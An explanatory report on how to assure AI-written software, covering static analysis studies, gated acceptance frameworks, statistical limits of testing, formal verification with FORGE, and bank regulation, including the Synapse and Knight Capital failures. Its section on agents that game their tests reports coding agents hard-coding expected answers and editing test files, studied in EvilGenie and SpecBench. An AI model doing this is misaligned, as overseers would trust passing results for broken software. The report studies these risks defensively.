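Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots to write checksum code, which detects corrupted data, and to comply fully with MISRA C++. A standard analysis tool found 13 violations in DeepSeek's code, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's. Unintended changes between signed and unsigned numbers, like the one above, caused 44 of the 155 violations.

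The study is now mostly of historical interest because it used one prompt per chatbot and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Even then, 12 of ChatGPT's violations came from a single line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected its only violation in the checksum algorithms when Umer pointed it out. An agent today can run the analysis tool itself and keep fixing the code until the warnings stop. DeepSeek's code broke the fewest rules but was the only code that failed to compile, which is a more lasting lesson.

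### The AUMOVIO study

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO, describes a coding assistant for production C and C++ code, with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. Agents usually decide when to run a check, but here developers can also run the verification tool at any time and on any code, including code they wrote themselves. The team reasons that a model is poorly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny.

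The researchers collected over 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's projects and the requirements each one had to meet. They held back 822 of the functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had the models write them again. Simple pattern checkers then counted violations of rules inspired by the automotive software standards MISRA and AUTOSAR. These include coding rules, on matters such as memory access, and architecture rules, on how the parts of a program fit together. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

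| Who wrote the code | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on AUMOVIO code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, with near-duplicates removed from the training code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
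| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The researchers warn against concluding that the models beat the engineers in C, although every model had fewer recorded violations. A pointer tells a program where to find data, and using an empty one can crash the program. The models checked for empty pointers in nearly every function. Engineers often left the check out because another part of the program had already made it, but the pattern checker couldn't take that other part into account and counted a violation. The models had also received the same rules in their prompts. In C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest violations.

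The extra checks take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code may take to run. They could also complicate structural coverage, since a test may have no natural way to reach a branch that handles a null pointer if the pointer is never null. The study didn't measure whether the code compiled, passed tests or met its requirements, so it can't show which code was safer.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then volunteered to use the assistant on their own work for two weeks. They rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 on average. Four used it daily and four rarely. When asked how often the output conformed to the rules, one answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". Despite the good automated scores, most evidently did not trust the output enough to skip checking it.

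Verification received four of ten votes for most-used tool, and the other two tools received three each. Zinovyeva and colleagues stress this lead, but a difference of one vote is no evidence of a preference. The more useful result is that developers also ran the verification tool on existing human-written code. All of this comes from a survey, and nobody recorded how much generated code the developers kept or how heavily they edited it first.

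### Admitting AI-made work unit by unit

A single rule for the whole project, such as "a person reviews everything", can waste effort on some parts and give false confidence in others. Tan's framework, also from October 2026, divides engineering work into units and specifies for each one whether AI may take part and what must happen before anyone uses the result.

| Type | How the unit's result gets released |
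|---|---|
| A | A fixed program checks the AI's output against an approved definition |
| B | A statistical test, calibrated on a sample, accepts outputs above a set score |
| C, adjudicate | An authorised person accepts or rejects the AI's draft |
| C, assist | An authorised person does the work, with AI advice |
| D | An established conventional tool does the work |
| E | People do the work without AI |

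Each unit has a record of its requirement, its acceptance method, the evidence for that method and any fallback for failed output. AI may take part only when the evidence is complete. For type A, the model's reliability doesn't matter, because a sound checker rejects bad output whatever produced it. But the checker can only enforce the approved definition, which may not capture the real requirement.

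Type B shows how much evidence it would take to trust a model on statistical grounds. If *k* accepted outputs all turn out to be correct, the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) with 95% confidence. Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes 299 correct outputs in a row. The result applies only to similar tasks and one version of the model, so the count restarts after a major update.

Tan also works out when a gated AI process is at least as good as the old one. If the fallback does as well as the old process on rejected work, the share of correct results rises by at least

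*P* × (*q* − *η* − *γ*)

where *P* is the share of AI outputs that the gate accepts and *q* is the old process's error rate on those same tasks. *η* is the share of accepted outputs that break the approved definition, and *γ* is the share that satisfy it but miss the real requirement. Suppose a gate accepts 80% of an agent's modules, *η* and *γ* are 1% each, and people would have got 5% of those modules wrong. The gain is at least 2.4 percentage points. If the gate accepts only easy modules, on which people err 1% of the time, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Comparing an agent's accepted work with people's overall error rate can therefore be very misleading.

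Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and divided the analysis into 17 units. In the only type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's shape, and a checker measured the shape against 23 conditions. Tan had first tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged designs. The program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Conventional tools did the stress calculations (type D), and Tan made the remaining judgements with AI drafts or advice (type C).

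The framework withheld a pass for one part and referred the result to human judgement because the calculated stress changed too much when the software used a finer grid. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the higher figure, and the limit Tan had set in advance was 5%. The stress was still only about 53% of the level at which the metal would start to deform permanently, which looks safe on its own. The cause of the change was a stress peak at the tip, but the approved rule had anticipated a peak only at the root.

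The run shows that someone can apply the method from start to finish, and that fixing the criteria in advance can keep a reviewer from deciding on the basis of a favorable number alone. But because it was a single run, and the framework's author both carried it out and reviewed it, it can't show that the method makes engineering safer or cheaper.

### What a small team could borrow

The shared rule is that no check is dropped because an agent says it has done the work, and a two-person team building a clinic's app can adopt it at no cost. One person can write the requirements and expected test results before the agent starts, and the other, who hasn't directed the agent, can review the code. Free tools can measure coverage and flag risky code. The team should run them where the agent can't change the settings or skip a step, much as AUMOVIO's developers can run their own checks.

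Tan's type D is also useful. If a validated library already calculates a clinical score correctly, the team has little reason to ask an agent for a new version. For the other parts, the team can record on one page what each must do, who or what accepts it and what happens if it fails.

Other parts of these standards are much harder to copy. Qualifying a code generator for level A software is a large project, and level A testing needs specialists and a lot of time. Even AUMOVIO's assistant relied on company code that already cited the requirement behind each function. A clinic without written requirements would have nothing for such a tool to check against.

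The hardest safeguard to replace is an outside reviewer with the power to withhold approval. An aircraft maker can't sell an aircraft until it convinces an aviation authority that its evidence is good enough. A small team in a lightly regulated field usually makes that decision itself, often with a deadline approaching and users waiting. Paying an experienced engineer to review the riskiest part is well worth doing, but the team can still ignore the engineer's advice.

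## What tests and mathematical proofs can establish

Passing tests is evidence that a program's failure rate is below some level, but only for the version tested and for uses like the ones in the tests. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones nobody thought to try. Both tests and proofs depend on someone having written down the right requirement.

### The rule of three

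Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of its uses. It gets through one use safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent uses with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no failures can work out how high *p* would have to be for such a clean run to be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

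*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that an insulin calculator fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. Tan's count of 299 correct outputs for a 1% error rate comes from the same equation. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

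The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would pass that many trials less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the program's failure rate is within the limit.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If all 30,000 trials use weights between 60 and 90 kg, they provide almost no evidence of how the software behaves when a nurse enters a weight in pounds. If they are near-copies of one case, they provide little more evidence than a single trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives limits that allow for doubt about independence, but no formula can compensate for cases the testers left out.

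### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Catastrophic failures of some aircraft systems must occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

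Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

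One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Testing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug that had to be removed. Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause errors most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

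Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

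A good track record gives less assurance than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So if a doctor's agent has built ten sound apps, there is a 1-in-12 chance that the next one is unsound. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000.

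Most clinic tools don't need anything like aircraft reliability, and many are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing could verify even the extreme reliability target they set in about 1.3 years if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. An insulin calculator is closer to that case than to a flight controller. A clinic that used it 40 times a day would take 750 working days to use it 30,000 times, but a computer could simulate those uses in minutes.

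The difficulty then is knowing the right answer in all 30,000 cases. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back at the pair's earlier paper. They write that now simulation is cheap, the doubt is about the test equipment and the "oracle", the source of the correct answers. They also explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can afford to collect, although their earlier paper is often read as setting a fixed number.

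A team can also add separate safeguards so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 did not let plants assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other safeguards as well. In a hospital, a pharmacist who checks every insulin dose is a similar safeguard.

### What a new release does to old evidence

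Suppose hospitals use the insulin calculator 2,000 times a week and it never fails. If the program goes unchanged for a year, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 35,000. If an agent updates the program every week, the limit for each version, based on its own record, is only about 1 in 670.

A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini think that operation alone can give confidence in a fix only if the changed program runs for a long time. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, accepts evidence from past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They think this wastes useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They propose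 carrying some of the evidence over, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

That confidence should depend on how often similar changes have made things worse. The regressions that Chen and colleagues found are a reason for caution, but a team can measure how often its own agent has caused regressions.

Even when a new version of a program is certainly better, applying beliefs about the old version to it gives over-optimistic predictions after testing, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In an invented example, an assessor thinks the old program is equally likely to be flawless or to have a fault that makes it fail in 1 of every 10 uses. In the new version, any such fault causes a failure in only 1 of every 100 uses. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor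 who still assumes the old failure rate will conclude that it is almost certainly flawless, since a fault that caused failures that often would have shown up. But the improvement also made any fault harder to detect. Such a fault had a 37% chance of staying hidden through all 100 tests, so the probability that the new version contains one is still about 27%.

A team can sometimes show that a change to one part of the software cannot affect another. If an agent rewrote only the help screens, the team can confirm that the file with the dose calculation is identical, receives the same inputs and runs on the same system. The existing evidence about the calculation then still holds. Traceability records make this easier to show.

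Teams can also rerun thousands of recorded cases after every change. But if the agent keeps editing the program until those cases pass, the cases are no longer a fair sample of future use, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent misreads 10 of a project's 500 requirements. If someone else writes the tests from the original requirements and the tests catch nine of the misreadings, one error remains in the released program. If the agent writes the tests too, they will often contain the same misreadings. If they catch only one, nine errors remain. In both cases, the test report for the released program shows only passes.

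Experiments suggest that this problem is real, although they don't show what the percentages would be in a clinical project. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests were significantly worse at detecting faults when a model wrote them after faulty code than when it wrote them independently. Fault detection was only 14% when the code came first. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw buggy code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour. Only 2.98% of their tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Most tests in any collection exercise parts of the program that work, so this low figure is less worrying than the increase in tests that confirm the bug.

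The easiest remedy is to write the expected results before the agent writes any code, which would expose a misreading like the one in the blood-pressure app. Testers can also compare the software's results with those of a validated calculator, or check simple relationships, such as whether doubling a patient's weight doubles the insulin dose until the dose reaches the limit. Asking a second model to write the tests helps less if that model reads the code first.

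### Agents that game their tests

An agent that works until its tests pass can also make them pass without solving the problem, as when Privacy International's agent wrote the expected answers into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems in a setting where they could easily copy in the answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both openly cheated in ways like these, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. Because the setting made cheating easy, the experiment shows that agents will sometimes game tests but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

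*SpecBench* (2026) tested agents on larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from file readers to operating system kernels. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined features as real users would. The gap between their scores on the two sets of tests varied, but its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of results exceeded, rose by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the code. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but some of it may come from unintentional errors, because features that work separately often fail together. In either case, a hospital would have software that passes tests of individual features but fails when those features are used together.

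Hidden tests are useful for large programs, and the agent should not be able to see or edit them. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little on their smaller problems, where a language model that inspected the agent's work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating. A team can easily use both hidden tests and a language model reviewer.

### Proving that code meets its specification

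In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. The insulin calculator's specification might require that, for every weight in kilograms, the program multiplies the weight by 0.2, shows no dose if the result is above 40 units, and otherwise shows the result rounded to the nearest unit.

Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, comes with a tool that turns the code and its specification into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a weight for which the code violates the specification. If the solver proves that no such weight exists, the code meets the specification for every weight.

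Suppose an agent's code rounds the dose before comparing it with 40. It then shows 40 units for patients who weigh between 200 and 202.5 kg, although the specification requires it to show no dose. Tests at 200 and 210 kg would pass, but the proof would fail.

Proofs suit frequent releases better than operating records do, because a computer can recheck a proof in minutes after a change, while a new operating record might take months to build up. However, the check covers only the properties in the specification, so a change could still make the screens confusing or slow.

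Proofs can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but they were more concerned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Until recently, AI models were poor at producing verified code. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite one benchmark in which success fell by 92% when the proof had to cover several functions working together. In another, models solved about 1 of 161 problems from start to finish in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI models have since become far better at writing such proofs, so neither figure shows what current models can do. A more lasting obstacle is that most companies write safety-critical software in languages like C and Java and have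 few engineers who can read a formal specification.

### How FORGE checks AI-written Java

FORGE, which Wei and colleagues presented in June 2026, tries to get around that obstacle. An AI agent writes ordinary Java, and other programs translate it into mathematical models and check those. The developer never has to read a formal model. The process has seven phases:

1. People write numbered requirements.
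2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code in stages, from the overall structure down to the details. It may use only a restricted form of Java that the later phases can translate. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles, follows the restrictions and has something in it for every requirement.
3. A program converts the Java into a structured model of the code.
4. A second program turns that model into a state machine, a map of the controller's modes and the events that move it from one to another.
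5. Templates generate input for three verification tools from these models.
6. Dafny checks each change of mode against its conditions. FDR4 looks for modes in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle proves that every mode has an available operation and that certain properties always hold. A final audit rejects proofs that succeeded only because there was nothing to prove.
7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for correcting the Java, and the agent tries again.

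The team ran FORGE five times on each of three controllers from published projects by others.

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Rounds until every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 2 |
| Last Response Engine, which keeps an underwater vehicle safe | 51 | 613 | 2 or 3 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that searches for gas leaks | 81 | 618 | 2 or 3 |

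All 15 runs ended with verified code, and the checks took under 15 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing. Dafny, FDR4 and Isabelle caught different faults. For example, only Isabelle caught that the agent had left the final mode empty in the Chemical Detector, which gave the controller nothing to do after finishing.

By contrast, none of 30 single attempts without feedback passed every check. This comparison overstates how dangerous the first drafts were, because all ten for the Chemical Detector failed to compile, which any coding agent would notice and fix, and all ten for SRanger clashed with a reserved word. In a more convincing comparison, the team let the agent correct compilation and translation errors but hid the results of the verification tools. All 15 of those runs ended with code that failed at least one tool.

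Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one company's model, on three event-driven controllers from the same research community, and that they had tuned the translation for those controllers. They also note that nobody has proved that the translated models mean the same as the Java code, and that the chain of tools has not gone through tool qualification. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review before relying on them.

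The most important limit for a clinic is that FORGE checks whether the code contains something for each requirement, but not whether it is correct. FORGE also generates Dafny's conditions from the Java code itself. If the agent wrote the wrong distance for avoiding an obstacle, the condition would probably contain the same wrong distance and the proof would succeed, just as tests can pass when they share an error with the code.

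FORGE is good evidence that an agent can repair its code when a proof fails, at least in programs of a few hundred lines. It does not show that the same approach would work for a hospital record system with a database, many users and changing access rules.

### A correct proof of the wrong dose limit

In another invented case, someone types 400 instead of 40 as the maximum dose in the insulin calculator's specification. An agent writes code that never shows a dose above 400 units, and a verification tool proves this for every weight. The code meets the specification and the proof is valid, but when a nurse enters 800 kg for an 80 kg patient, the calculator proposes 160 units, ten times the right dose.

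More tests would not help if their expected results came from the same specification, and neither would a better model or a second proof tool. The team could add another rule, such as a maximum dose per kilogram of recorded weight, and prove that the code obeys both rules. But someone would still have to choose the maximum and make sure the recorded weight was right.

This is a validation mistake, so catching it takes people who know what a safe dose looks like. Formal methods can help them a little because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, such methods can clarify what a specification implies. With a limit of 400 units and a dose of 0.2 units per kilogram, the calculator would propose a dose for a patient weighing 2,000 kg. Any clinician who saw that figure would know the limit was wrong, but the team has to think to work it out and show it to a clinician.

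## AI-built software in banks and financial firms

Banks rarely need a regulator's approval before they put software into use. Supervisors license the firm, examine how it manages risk and penalise it when its controls fail, but they usually leave the firm to decide whether a program is ready. The main exception is that supervisors must approve in advance the statistical models that some large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold.

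In one hypothetical case, a loan officer at a large bank has a coding agent build a tool that divides an applicant's monthly debts by monthly income and flags anyone above 43%. In another, two founders use the same agent to build a savings app. The loan officer's bank has a risk department, auditors and visiting examiners. The founders have none of these, and they must reach customers through a licensed bank because taking deposits requires a bank licence.

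If the loan officer's tool reads annual income as monthly income, an applicant who earns $5,000 a month and owes $2,500 of it will appear to owe 4% of income instead of 50%. The bank is answerable for the loans it makes as a result. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) states that an institution remains responsible for the code it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### US model risk guidance

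The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Under the guidance, banks should test a model during development, have independent experts challenge it, and monitor it in use. They should usually also validate it before first use by checking its reliability and limits.

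The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The loan officer's tool is therefore probably not a model. If the officer asked the agent to estimate each applicant's chance of default from past loans, the resulting tool probably would be a model. The new definition is narrower than the 2011 one, which didn't require a method to be complex.

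The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Coding agents are therefore out of scope, but a conventional statistical model, such as one that predicts loan defaults, is covered in the same way whether an agent or a team of people wrote its code. For tools outside the guidance, the regulators expect each bank to choose suitable controls itself.

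The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on models. They will not criticize even a large bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The founders' company is not a bank, so the guidance affects it only if its partner bank uses a model the company supplies and decides to validate that model.

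In April the regulators also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

### Spreadsheets and other tools that employees build

Banks have long worried about "end-user computing", meaning tools that staff build outside the IT department. In 2012, a spreadsheet used in a risk model at JPMorgan divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as its author had intended. The bank's own inquiry concluded that this error probably halved the model's measure of volatility. At the time, one trading desk was building up positions that eventually lost over $6 billion, although the error was far from the only cause.

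The United States has no general rule for such tools. Listed companies must keep effective controls over their financial reporting, including any spreadsheet that feeds into the accounts. Otherwise, banks rely on their own policies. Under a typical policy, staff register important tools, restrict who can edit them and have a colleague check the formulas. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority goes further. Banks covered by its model risk policy should consider applying relevant model controls to important rule-based calculations that aren't models, which could include the loan officer's tool.

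These policies depend on the bank knowing that a tool exists. Its IT staff can scan shared drives for spreadsheets, but they may never find a web application that an employee built on an outside platform. The internal application containing a Brazilian bank's financial information that Axios found exposed may have been a tool of this kind. *When vibe coding goes wrong* (Williams, 2026) reports that financial advisers are also rushing to build their own AI tools, and that experts advise controlling the data that goes into and comes out of them. If the loan officer tests the tool by pasting real applications into an outside service, customers' data leaves the bank before anyone can review the code.

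### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other licensed financial firms in the EU. It makes a firm's management body responsible for technology risk. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. They must also report major incidents to their regulator, with the first report due within hours.

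Under DORA's detailed rules, whoever approves a change must be independent of the people who request and implement it. The rules on developing software also apply, in proportion to risk, to systems that staff build outside the IT department. If the loan officer worked for a German bank, someone else would therefore have to test and approve the tool. These duties are the same whether the officer wrote the code by hand or had AI write it and never read it.

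DORA also covers suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their technology service contracts, include certain terms in those contracts, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. A coding agent that runs on its maker's servers would probably count as a technology service, so a bank whose developers depend on one needs to know how they would work without it.

DORA does not require a company with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets to have an independent control function for technology risk, and it sets simpler rules for certain small payment and investment firms. A licensed firm with two founders would still need change control, and one founder could at least approve the other's changes. If the firm had no licence and only supplied software to a bank, DORA would affect it mainly through its contract with the bank.

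### How small companies reach customers through partner banks

US regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers works in a similar way but is not binding. Under the guidance, a bank should check a supplier's finances, experience and security before signing a contract. It should secure access to data and the right to audit, and it should also plan for the supplier's failure and monitor the supplier after signing. The bank remains responsible for the service. If the supplier is a two-person company, the bank's review may be the only outside check before launch, and it often relies on documents that the company provides. An AI agent can write a convincing testing policy in minutes, so the bank would learn more by asking for a demonstration.

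In the founders' app, customers might see individual balances on their phones while the bank holds all their money in one pooled account. Only a ledger, a record of every deposit and withdrawal, shows how much belongs to each person. Some companies pay a middleman to connect the app to the bank and keep the ledger.

Suppose the founders' agent writes a ledger that counts a $100 deposit twice whenever a weak phone signal makes the app resend the request. After 1,000 such errors, the ledger shows $100,000 more than the bank holds. Each customer's screen looks plausible, and early testers with good reception would see nothing wrong. Daily reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with the bank's records, would reveal the first error within a day.

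Synapse Financial Technologies was a middleman between apps and banks, and its ledger did not match the banks' records. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) alleges in its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) that by September 2023, both Synapse and Evolve Bank & Trust knew Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should for the apps' customers. It says Synapse then moved many customers' money to other banks while Evolve kept handling their card payments and incoming transfers, which made the money harder to track.

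Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On 11 May it cut off Evolve's access to customer balances, and Evolve and another bank froze transactions. The court-appointed trustee put the overall shortfall at $60 million to $90 million. Some customers waited more than eight months for their money, and many have never received all of it. Some said they could not afford food or rent. One saver had about $53,000 locked in an account with Yotta, an app that used Synapse, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025).

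Federal deposit insurance did not help, because it pays when a bank fails and none of these banks had. American Banker's *California fines Yotta $1M for deceiving savers* reports that at least 18,155 Californians lost access to at least $28 million through Yotta, an average of about $1,500 each. On the day Yotta moved its customers' money to a Synapse subsidiary, Yotta's chief executive said of Synapse's founder, "I don't trust Sankaet". A federal fund has set aside about $46.2 million for Synapse's victims, less than the estimated shortfall.

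The Synapse case is relevant to the founders because it shows how much damage a wrong ledger can do when nobody resolves a known mismatch. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI wrote Synapse's software, and they don't establish that a programming error caused the shortfall, since Synapse and Evolve blame each other.

The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, received more than a thousand inquiries and complaints about Synapse and proposed a rule in response. Banks that let another company keep their custodial deposit account records would need continuous access to those records, daily reconciliation and an independent check every year, according to Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*. A small team can reconcile its records daily without waiting for a rule, and this works even if nobody on the team can read the code.

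### Knight Capital and change control for trading systems

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software release. AI wrote none of the code, since coding agents did not exist. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened:

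1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function that sent customers' orders to the market in smaller pieces. It left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on eight servers in stages. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed.
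4. From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally did not read such emails, and nobody acted on these.
5. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter was gone.
6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. That activated Power Peg on those servers too.

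In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. It lost about $10 million a minute.

The new code did its job wherever Knight had installed it, so more testing of that code would not have prevented the loss. The SEC concentrated on the controls around it:

| What Knight lacked | What it could have done |
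|---|---|
| A second technician's check of the installation | Found the missed server |
| A retest of Power Peg after the 2005 change | Shown that it no longer stopped |
| A comparison of orders sent with orders received | Exposed the flood of extra orders |
| An automatic stop linked to the firm's capital limits | Cut off trading early |
| Instructions for handling incidents | Told staff when to disconnect the system |

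Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more widely. According to the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

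The SEC's market access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. Under EU rules, a person designated by senior management must review any material change to a live algorithmic trading system before the firm makes it. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

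A two-person trading company that connects through a broker avoids most of the US duties because the broker has to apply the controls. These controls protect the broker and the market much better than they protect the two traders, whose AI-built program can lose all their money without exceeding a limit.

### What regulators have said about coding agents

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has addressed coding agents directly. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists "software development agents" among the kinds of AI agent that member firms are beginning to explore. He adds that AI agents may lack the "transparency and predictability" that traditional supervision assumes. His statement creates no new duties, and FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

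FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and decide where a person must step in. These suggestions suit coding agents well, because a log could show an investigator what the builder asked for. But code generation is one of many uses on FINRA's list, as Goodwin (2026) notes, and the most common is summarising documents.

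Other regulators have said less about AI-written code than about AI agents that escape control and attacks on banks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese AI models, use AI agents for cyber defence and can control autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, including AI agents, for all financial institutions.

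The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when a financial institution uses AI for decisions such as approving credit or opening accounts. Kang argues that the same concern should apply to code that an agent writes for those decisions. This extension is reasonable, but the regulator has not stated it as a rule.

According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, US state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to federal bank regulators, who left AI agents out of their guidance.

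### Whether existing controls are enough

The best argument for relying on existing controls is that the important ones work regardless of who wrote the software. An automatic trading limit would have contained Knight's loss whether a technician or an AI agent had caused the fault, and daily reconciliation catches ledger errors made by either. Firms also have a duty to manage risk even without specific guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes this point about US banks, whose regulators have signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance.

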